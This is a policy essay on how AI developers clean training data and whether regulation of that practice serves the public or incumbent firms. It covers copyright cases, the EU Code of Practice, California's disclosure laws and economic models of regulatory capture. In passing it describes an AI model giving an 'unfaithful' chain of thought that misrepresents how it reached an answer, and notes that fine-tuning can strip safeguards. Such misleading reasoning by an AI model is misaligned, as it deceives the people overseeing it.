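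Google's reasoning was technically sound. If a model learns from messages that stay on millions of phones, the developer has no central dataset to check for errors or show to an inspector. This keeps the messages private from the developer, but it also shields the developer from inspection. Regulators would have to either accept other evidence, such as tests of the finished model, or forbid a method that protects privacy.

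Yew and Judge list this case under avoidance, but by Wu's definition it is at least partly an attempt at change, because Google was trying to influence a law that did not yet exist. The attempt seems to have had limited success. The final AI Act has no explicit exemption for privacy techniques, although its requirement that companies summarise their training data takes account of trade secrets. The argument also barely applies to today's largest language models, whose developers gather most of the text in one place before training.

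The industry has kept asking for favourable treatment of privacy-enhancing technologies. Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) calls on governments to offer regulatory clarity and incentives for their use. EAIF (2026), an industry group, objected to a proposed EU safeguard that would require AI developers to find and remove sensitive personal data, such as health records. It argued that a company has to process such data to find it, and the law restricts that processing. It wanted legislators to replace "prescriptive filtering mandates" with a framework that relies on testing and privacy techniques. The legal problem it describes is real, but companies may clean data voluntarily and still oppose a duty to do so.

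### Copyright lawsuits in 2026

The largest copyright case over training data so far concerned how Anthropic obtained and kept books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could train its models on books under fair use and could scan printed books it had bought, but he did not excuse it for downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Hamit (2026), in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement*, reports that the ruling exposed Anthropic to damages of up to $150,000 for each work it had wilfully infringed. For the roughly 500,000 works in the settlement, the maximum would have been about $75 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026.

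Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. Anthropic also certified that it had not used this material in any commercial model. These terms come from Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the authors' law firms. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over what its models produce. The duty to destroy does not extend to trained models.

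The infringement lay in acquiring and keeping the books, so a filter applied just before training would not have prevented this liability. Anthropic had to change where its books came from. It spent tens of millions of dollars on used books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, according to Business Standard's *How Anthropic ended up paying $1.5 bn for training Claude*. A model learns the same things from a scanned book as from a pirated copy, so replacing pirated copies with scans can save a company billions of dollars without making the model any safer.

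The law on training itself remains unsettled. The ruling in favour of training on books came from one trial judge, Alsup, and Thubron points out in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that the settlement means no appeal court will test it. Anthropic's deputy general counsel therefore overstated the position by saying, after the settlement won approval, that the ruling "remains the law today". Two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he warned that AI-generated books could flood the market for human ones, and that this could defeat a fair-use defence if authors brought better evidence. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the main cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

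Courts also disagree about whether a company harms authors by failing to buy a licence. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit counted the loss of a potential market for training licences against ROSS, whereas both California judges refused to count such a loss. The law firm suggests that the answer may depend on whether a court first finds that the training put the work to a new use. Until the question is settled, removing unlicensed work helps protect a company against an unfavourable ruling, and this protection would become more valuable if other courts followed the Third Circuit.

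Companies also face claims over what their models produce. In November 2025, a New York judge let 14 publishers proceed with claims against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, because they had given examples of its model's answers containing nearly identical copies of their articles. The judge also said Cohere was free to republish the underlying facts (Tobitt, 2025, *Publishers versus AI*). Besides its technical uses, deduplication reduces this legal risk.

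### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, about 1,000 of which outside checks had confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it released a new version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

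There were both legal and safety reasons to remove the images, as there always are with images of this kind. LAION did not sell a commercial model, so it probably did not clean up the list to burden competitors. The new version could not fix models that developers had already trained on the old list, or remove existing copies of it.

Outsiders discovered the problem because LAION had published its data. A company with similar links in a private dataset would have had the same legal duty, but outsiders would have been much less likely to find them.

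### Why companies keep their data secret

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told Fortune in August 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford large filtering experiments, "and who knows if they do it". Fortune also paraphrased her as saying that competition and copyright risk lead these companies to avoid revealing how they pretrain their models. Both explanations are plausible, though EleutherAI publishes its own data and so looks better by comparison.

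Companies keep their training data secret for commercial and legal reasons. The choice and mixture of data affect how good a model is, and a rival could copy a published recipe. Authors could also use a published list of sources to find out whether they had grounds to sue. In Wu's terms, secrecy lowers the chance of detection. EleutherAI's best-known dataset, the Pile, contained pirated e-books and YouTube subtitles. Because the dataset was public, journalists could examine it and then ask which companies had trained on it.

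Companies that keep their data secret also hide how they clean it. A company that announced it had removed two million pirated books would be admitting that it once had them, and after Alsup's ruling that could be enough to make it liable. Even a careful company may therefore say little unless a disclosure law requires more, so its silence is poor evidence that it does no filtering.

Biderman also objects to the claim, which she attributes to OpenAI in particular, that training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. She and the rest of the *Deep Ignorance* team screened their whole dataset using less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training, so size alone is a weak excuse. Litigation can also expose what a company keeps secret. Anthropic had told its staff not to discuss its book-scanning project publicly, but the public learned of it from unsealed court documents.

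### How far the law explains data cleaning

Legal caution is enough to explain why companies remove personal data, illegal images and pirated work. The Anthropic settlement shows how much a lawsuit can cost.

Legal exposure is a much weaker explanation for removing lawful text about dangerous subjects. In most cases anyone may own and read a published virology paper. The paper may be under copyright, but so may a paper on a harmless subject, so copyright cannot explain why a company would remove only the first. A filter meant to avoid copyright claims would select documents by owner, whereas hazard filters select them by subject.

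The main legal reason for hazard filtering would be to reduce liability for future harm. If someone used a model to help make a weapon and the victims sued the model's developer, the developer could cite its filter as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But the filter could also help the victims by showing that the developer had foreseen the danger, and they could ask why it had let some hazardous material through. How a court would weigh these points is uncertain.

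Liability explains filtering best for open-weight models, because their developers have few other lasting safeguards to cite. A company that runs a model on its own computers could instead cite its screening of questions and answers. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains OpenAI's filtering of training data for its open-weight model better than its use of the same filters for GPT-4o, whose parameters it keeps private. It could still explain the GPT-4o filtering, because a narrow filter costs so little that even a small reduction in legal risk might justify it.

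## How company practice becomes the legal standard

A company that cleans its data to avoid lawsuits is adapting to existing rules. It can also influence future rules by persuading regulators that its current practice is the proper one. Yew and Judge would class this persuasion as a change mechanism. A rule modelled on the company's practice costs it very little to follow, while a competitor that works differently has to change.

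A company practice usually becomes a legal standard gradually. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to find text about weapons in its training data. It describes this in its safety framework, the published policy on which safeguards it applies at each level of model capability. Its staff then present the method to the people drafting a law, code or technical standard, who may have few other examples. The drafters include it as good practice, or as part of the "state of the art", meaning the best methods currently available. After that, a regulator can ask other developers why they do something else.

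### Safety frameworks and the EU Code

The clearest example so far is the safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In July 2025 the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to having a "state-of-the-art" framework much like these, with tiers based mainly on what a model can do and safeguards for each tier.

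Many groups besides companies took part in the drafting. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, developers, safety experts, civil society groups and representatives of EU member states. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, and they produced three drafts before the final Code. The Code's resemblance to company frameworks suggests that the drafters borrowed the idea, but does not show that a company wrote the passage.

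The Code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. But *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models?* notes that the Commission presents the Code as the simplest way to comply, so companies have a practical reason to sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand information from developers, gain access to models and order recalls.

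The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers only models that the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, practices that the largest companies developed for themselves could become the benchmark for many smaller ones.

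### Data cleaning in the Code

The Code treats data cleaning as optional. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to use "appropriate" safety measures that can withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning. It gives eight examples, and signatories can choose among them or use something else. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include screening a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting who can use it.

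The Code's example of data cleaning is the removal of data that might teach a model to produce an "unfaithful" chain of thought, which is written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A company that had steered the passage to reward its own weapons filter would more likely have chosen an example from weapons research. The evidence for filtering is also weaker when the target is a model's behaviour, as in this example, than when it is scientific knowledge.

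Other parts of the Code could still make filtering hard to avoid. One of its opening principles is that signatories will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most leading developers filtered their data and published good results, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, could decide that filtering is the state of the art. It might then expect developers that don't filter to explain why.

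The requirement for robust safeguards may put more pressure on developers of open-weight models, who have few lasting safeguards besides data filtering, and a determined attacker can undo even that. An open-weight developer covered by the chapter might therefore have little choice but to filter, for technical reasons that need not involve lobbying.

Legal advice can also lead companies to treat an example as an expectation. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists data filtering among the measures that "may be appropriate". *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that signatories that identify systemic risks "must implement" measures to reduce them, and that these measures "include filtering training data". Both summaries are defensible, but a client who read the second one quickly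 could conclude that filtering is compulsory.

The Code is stricter about cybersecurity than about data cleaning. It lists specific security measures, and a signatory that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it to the AI Office. The drafters could have treated data cleaning the same way, but they left it as an example.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a report that describes the training data, all the safety measures it used, including any safety filtering, and the limitations of those measures. The AI Office can use the report to question a company's claims about filtering. The public may learn nothing from the report, because the company can send it privately.

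### Rules that require disclosure

The Code's transparency chapter also covers data cleaning, but only as something to document. According to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapter includes a form on which developers can record the information the AI Act requires. Under an annex to the Act, this information includes how the developer curated its data, for example by cleaning and filtering. The AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build products on the model receive a separate part of it.

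The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission's template for the summary has a section on measures to remove illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse. The template does not require developers to remove lawful text about dangerous subjects. One of the summary's main purposes is to help copyright holders find out whether a company has used their work.

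California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a federal court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. One topic is whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

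AB 2013 requires companies to state publicly why they clean their data. This could help readers distinguish hazard filtering from quality filtering, but a high-level summary may not contain enough detail. A developer could write that it cleaned its data "to improve quality and safety" without saying what it removed or how much. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) makes a similar point about artists: a summary may name a dataset, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of the works in it.

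None of these rules requires developers to filter out lawful but hazardous material.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it require hazard filtering? | Who receives the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | No | No, it lists data filtering as an option | The AI Office |
| EU Code, documentation form | No, but the AI Act requires the information | No | The AI Office on request, and in part companies that build on the model |
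| EU training-data summary | Yes | No | The public |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | No | The public |

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing it. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI also relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, private property and due process, among other rights.

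On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law was constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

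Other companies have been more willing to accept AB 2013. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a campaign group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are among those working to comply. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information that they had mostly kept secret, so it is not an example of company practice becoming law.

### Which companies signed the Code

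Among American companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which lists data cleaning as an option, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. This is consistent with its California lawsuit, in which it objects to disclosing its data. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

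The signatures are weak evidence about who shaped the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, so the safety chapter probably required fewer changes from them than from a company without one. That could be because they influenced the Code in their favour, or because its drafters thought their frameworks were a sensible model. Meta's refusal to sign shows that the Code did not suit every large company. Meta's main models at the time were open-weight, and developers cannot apply several of the Code's safeguards to such models after release. This may have contributed to Meta's decision, but the company gave a different reason.

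### Who influences the people writing the rules

Researchers have studied industry influence by interviewing experts and by examining what companies submit to regulators. Neither kind of study deals specifically with data cleaning.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people from academia, government and civil society. The table shows the six channels of influence that came up most often.

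| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, testify and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote particular research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold, select or distort what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for the company or its staff | 7 |
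| Media capture | Influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the closest match to the route described here, because Wei and colleagues define it to include setting "default standards" and ways of measuring success. A developer could do both by publishing the first detailed account of a data filter, along with a test for judging it. The interviews show which channels experts worry about, but not how much difference each one makes. A company that funds outside research into filtering might also be acting responsibly.

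Wei and colleagues set a looser test for regulatory capture than Carpenter and Moss, because they do not require proof of intent. But they agree that a company that persuades regulators to adopt a rule that serves the public has not captured them. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

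The other study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tests the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. It examined public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files with little readable text reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664. The study used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

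Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies included more than twice as many citations as businesses did. University commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The team suggests that companies may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

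The team also checked 779 commenters for citations of their own work. Just over half cited it at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Only 10 of the 38 were businesses. Businesses' own work made up 15.6 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. The businesses' own research was more likely to be a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review.

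Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. This is evidence against a simple version of the accusation, but the study would probably miss much of what matters for data cleaning. Most of the sources that businesses cited were websites, and the team did not analyse their content. Companies publish their safety frameworks and many of their accounts of filtering on their own websites. The method for finding self-citations also works less well on websites than on research articles, so it may undercount how often companies cited their own policies.

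The study does not measure whether comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals never led to one. Counting how often an agency mentions comments would not show whether they changed a rule either. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court. Other research the team cites has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Showing that a company put data filtering into a particular rule would therefore require tracing how that rule's wording changed.

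### When borrowing becomes capture

Regulators have good reason to borrow from companies, which have most of the relevant experience. Cleaning trillions of words involves choices about labels, thresholds and how much scientific text to lose, which an official is unlikely to have faced. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were too few of them, and supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical knowledge.

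Dickinson draws the opposite lesson from regulators' lack of knowledge, and would rely mostly on general principles of law, such as liability for harm. Company practice could still become a legal standard under this approach. A court deciding whether an AI developer had taken reasonable care would probably consider what other developers normally do, so the largest companies' habits could influence the result.

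Regulators can also get advice on data filtering from people outside the major companies, such as the researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment both came out a month after the Code, so its drafters could not have relied on the published versions. The results still support including filtering as an option, at least for removing scientific knowledge. Regulators can reasonably adopt a practice that works even if the company that developed it also benefits.

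The case for capture would be much stronger if a rule's wording closely followed one firm's method. If guidance required a keyword search followed by a particular kind of classifier, with a threshold that matched one company's existing system, other developers would have to rebuild their filters even if theirs worked just as well. Such a rule could also become outdated quickly. Dickinson warns that early regulation can lock in early designs. Data filtering is a good example, because less than a year after the Code came out, Rathi and Radford reported better results from filtering individual tokens than from removing whole documents. The Code avoids this problem because it refers to filtering only in general terms.

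A rule could also favour one company by excluding alternatives that protect the public equally well. For data cleaning, these might include the removable parts that Roland and colleagues propose, or careful screening of questions and answers for a model that stays on its developer's own computers. The Code leaves room for both because it recognises methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and encourages developers to reduce biological risks without losing useful biomedical abilities. A rule that accepted only data filtering would need strong evidence that the other methods were worse.

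Companies might also use data cleaning to avoid a stricter duty, for example by offering to filter their data voluntarily if legislators dropped a requirement for independent testing. The public could lose from this bargain even if the filters worked well. The Code does not seem to involve such a trade, because the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks and did not specify data cleaning as the method. Critics who fear weak regulation have more reason to examine the part of the Code that lets each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided it justifies them to the AI Office.

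On this evidence, the Code's treatment of data cleaning does not look like regulatory capture, although its text does not identify who proposed data filtering as an example. That could change as officials interpret and revise the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommended a review about every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between, and hoped the safety chapter would become a starting point for global standards. A review, new guidance or a global standard could turn data filtering from an example into a requirement, and its details would determine which companies benefited.

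## Whether a data-cleaning duty would burden rivals more

If a government made data filtering compulsory, the largest developers would have to pay for it too. A large developer might still support the duty if it gained more from its competitors' difficulties than it spent on compliance. None of the rules in the previous section imposes such a duty, so the best available evidence comes from economic models and other industries.

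### How a firm can profit from a costly rule

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to sell at a loss, and it can gain even if they stay in business, because they will produce less and the price will rise. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

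Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that accept the market price. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, measured at the quantity it was already selling. For a small change, the model implies that:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × s / (s + d)

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. When the price rises by a dollar, the rivals supply s more units and customers buy d fewer.

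Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer charges $10 for a unit of service that costs it $6. A new duty adds $1 to its rivals' marginal cost and $0.10 to its own average cost. If s and d are equal, the price rises by $0.50 and the leader's profit per unit grows from $4.00 to $4.40. If customers can easily switch to something else, d is much larger, and the price might rise by only $0.05, which would reduce the leader's profit per unit to $3.95.

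A rule that raises rivals' costs may still benefit the public, or even the rivals. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that raising rivals' costs could increase or reduce prices, rivals' profits and overall welfare. Their main welfare calculation adds up the gains and losses of buyers and sellers in one market, so it would leave out a benefit such as a lower risk of biological weapons.

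Data cleaning fits this model only in part. A developer cleans its data once for each AI model, however many customers use it, so the duty would be mostly a fixed cost. Fixed costs affect prices mainly by driving firms out of a market or discouraging them from entering.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a rise in fixed costs even when the rise is the same for every firm. An equal rise in variable costs typically does not help it. The difference arises because, in most models of competition among a few firms, each firm that leaves the market raises the remaining firms' profits by more than the previous one did.

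Suppose three identical firms each earn $9 million before fixed costs of $6 million, leaving a profit of $3 million. If there were only two firms, each would earn $16 million before fixed costs. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of a standard textbook model. A new duty that costs each firm $3 million would reduce each firm's profit to zero, so one firm would leave. The two remaining firms would then each make a profit of $7 million, more than twice what they made before the duty.

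This only works if the duty is expensive enough to drive a firm out of the market. If it cost $1 million, all three firms would stay and each would make $2 million instead of $3 million. A leading developer would gain little from a cheap filtering duty unless its rivals were already close to leaving.

### Which costs fall hardest on small firms

The table compares two invented duties for two invented firms, each of which spends a tenth of its revenue on training.

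| Duty | Cost to a firm with $10 billion in revenue | Cost to a firm with $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $5 million | 0.05% of revenue | 25% of revenue |
| Filter that uses 1% of training compute | 0.1% of revenue ($10 million) | 0.1% of revenue ($20,000) |

The fixed duty could ruin the small firm. The filter costs the large firm twice as much as the fixed duty does, but it gives the large firm no advantage because it costs both firms the same share of their revenue.

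The cost of the filter is proportional to a firm's size only if a smaller firm trains a proportionally smaller model. A firm with few customers that trained a model as large as the leader's would pay as much as the leader, with less revenue to cover it. Scanning also takes a larger share of a small model's computing budget, but the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* showed that the sums are minor.

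The costs of building and testing a classifier, paying experts to label examples, writing documentation and undergoing audits could disadvantage small firms because they grow slowly, if at all, with the size of the developer. Even a small firm may be able to afford the technical part. The WMDP team spent $200,000 on its data and questions, which would be 1 per cent of the small firm's revenue in the example. A duty would probably have to include extensive paperwork or outside audits to cost anything like $5 million, so its effect on competition would depend mostly on how legislators wrote those parts.

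Openly published filters would reduce the technical cost further. If a research group or government institute released a tested classifier, a small developer could use it for little more than the price of the computing. A regulator could also accept the use of that classifier as compliance, so the developer would not have to prove that its own filter worked. But a classifier that recognises hazardous documents can also help someone find them. And if many developers relied on one approved filter, its mistakes would affect all of their models.

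The burden also depends on what a firm sells. A company that builds models for virologists could lose the data its product needs, while one that builds customer-service chatbots would lose almost nothing. A large general-purpose developer would fall in between, and could more easily afford to train a separate version for vetted laboratories. An exemption for small firms would not help a large biology company, and a small one might benefit more from an exemption for legitimate research than from less paperwork.

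### Which firms lobby for regulation

In 2009 the US Congress debated whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and dominated the industry, was the loudest supporter. Smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the economists Macedoni and Weinberger use the case to introduce their research on whether large firms generally favour strict rules.

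*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), an early version of the research, begins with a model in which regulation can raise both fixed and marginal costs. In the model, higher fixed costs push out the least productive firms, and the survivors take their customers. The model predicts that large firms will lobby for rules that raise fixed costs and small firms will lobby against them. Neither will lobby for rules that raise only marginal costs, because these burden all firms in proportion. Large firms would oppose a rule that lowered fixed costs. By this reasoning, a large developer that wanted to hold back its rivals would favour a duty with expensive audits and be unenthusiastic about a free public filter.

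To test the model, the economists started with 2.28 million reports on lobbying of the US government between 1999 and 2020. They used keywords to select reports on relevant kinds of regulation, then kept those from companies whose financial accounts they could look up. This left 127,850 reports.

The reports do not have to state a position, and searching for the word "support" can mislead. One company, for example, reported supporting a resolution that disapproved of an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases, which probably means it opposed stricter rules. The economists therefore read 3,086 reports themselves and judged that 1,434 favoured stricter regulation, 387 opposed it and 1,265 gave no clear position. They trained two classifiers on these judgements and applied them to the full set. The classifiers were right 81 and 86 per cent of the time on average.

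Larger firms were more likely to support regulation, but in this version the effect of size was tiny. Doubling a firm's sales was associated with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in its chance of supporting stricter rules. The link with market share was clearer, as a firm with ten percentage points more of its industry's sales was about 2 points more likely to support them. Both effects were statistically significant, though the evidence for sales was weaker with one of the classifiers. Size was more strongly related to support in industries that a few firms dominate, as the model predicts.

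The classifiers marked about 97 per cent of the reports with an identifiable position as supportive, compared with 79 per cent of those the economists had read themselves. The hand-read reports covered selected topics and used clearer language, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the classifiers' labels.

The later version, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), uses large language models to classify more than 20,000 reports. The ProMarket essay gives a much larger estimate, with a firm at the 75th percentile of sales 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. According to Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, about two-thirds of the reports with a clear position supported regulation. The finding has the same direction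 in both versions, but its size seems to depend heavily on how the researchers classify the reports and which firm characteristics they hold constant.

Macedoni and Weinberger also considered other reasons why large firms might support regulation, such as wanting to shape the rules, advertise the quality of their products or improve their reputations. They tested these explanations with data on lobbying and research spending and ratings of social responsibility, and the link between firm size and support for regulation remained. They also found that more small firms closed in industries where regulation increased, though they accept that this does not prove regulation was the cause.

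Lobbying reports may still overstate business support for regulation, because a company can openly record its support and describe its opposition vaguely. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that listed US firms spend more on lobbying against climate measures (an average of $267,000 a year) than on lobbying for them ($195,000). The opponents tend to emit more carbon, and the supporters tend to produce more green innovation. A firm's position on regulation can therefore depend on what it makes as well as its size.

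None of these studies is about data cleaning, and the lobbying reports predate ChatGPT. The studies make it reasonable to suspect the motives of a large AI company that asks for expensive rules, but they can't show why any particular company does so. It is also unclear how their findings apply to AI. Macedoni and Weinberger found that firms with a lot of debt and specialised equipment tend to oppose regulation, while firms whose main assets are intangible, such as software, tend to support it. Frontier developers depend on both valuable software and very expensive data centres.

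### Whether to regulate developers or their customers

A data-cleaning duty could apply to the company that trains a general-purpose model or to the companies that adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this choice as a game between a regulator, a "generalist" that builds the model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The generalist invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

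The table works through the simplest case in the paper, with revenue split equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety level | Safety after the generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

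With no rule, each firm does half the safety work. When the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist now has to do the work or leave the market. Final safety falls slightly, and the generalist takes nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. Such a rule can't backfire if it requires at least the level of safety the firms would have reached without it.

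Rules for both firms work much better in this example, doubling safety and raising each firm's profit. Each firm would benefit if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. If so, a developer could sincerely want a duty that also applies to itself, and expect to profit from it, without wanting to harm a competitor.

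For data cleaning, the model supports regulating the company that does the pretraining. A hospital software firm that buys access to a finished AI model can't remove anything from that model's pretraining data. If the law made only that firm responsible for hazardous knowledge, the developer could skip the filtering and leave its customer to find a less effective remedy. A duty that is lenient towards large developers could therefore burden small companies more than one that applies to the developers directly.

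The model includes only one generalist, so it can't show whether a duty would help one developer at another's expense. It also assumes that specialists never make an AI model less safe, although fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A realistic law might need to cover such fine-tuning too.

### Exemptions for small developers

According to National Law Review, California's SB 53 has two thresholds. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also exempt small firms. SB 53 is mainly about transparency and does not prescribe data filtering, but legislators could use similar thresholds to limit which companies a filtering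 duty covers.

Exempting firms with less than $500 million in revenue would remove most of the disadvantage in the earlier example. The firm with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing, and the hypothetical $5 million cost would be about 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest firm covered. With a $100 million threshold, it would be 5 per cent.

The computing threshold already excludes most small firms. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $4 an hour, training a model with 10^26 calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $280 million. A company that can spend that much on one model may have little revenue, but it is not a small business in the usual sense.

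According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators considering SB 53 responded to opponents' concerns by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Both changes made the bill less useful to a company that wanted to burden its rivals. Dropping the audits probably removed one of the most expensive fixed costs a safety law can impose.

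The exemption is only partial. The law firm ZwillGen points out that frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which should take little work to provide.

The revenue test also applies to some small laboratories because it counts their affiliates' revenue. The law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company would therefore count as large, while an independent one with the same staff and model might not. This seems fair if the aim is to exempt firms that can't afford to comply.

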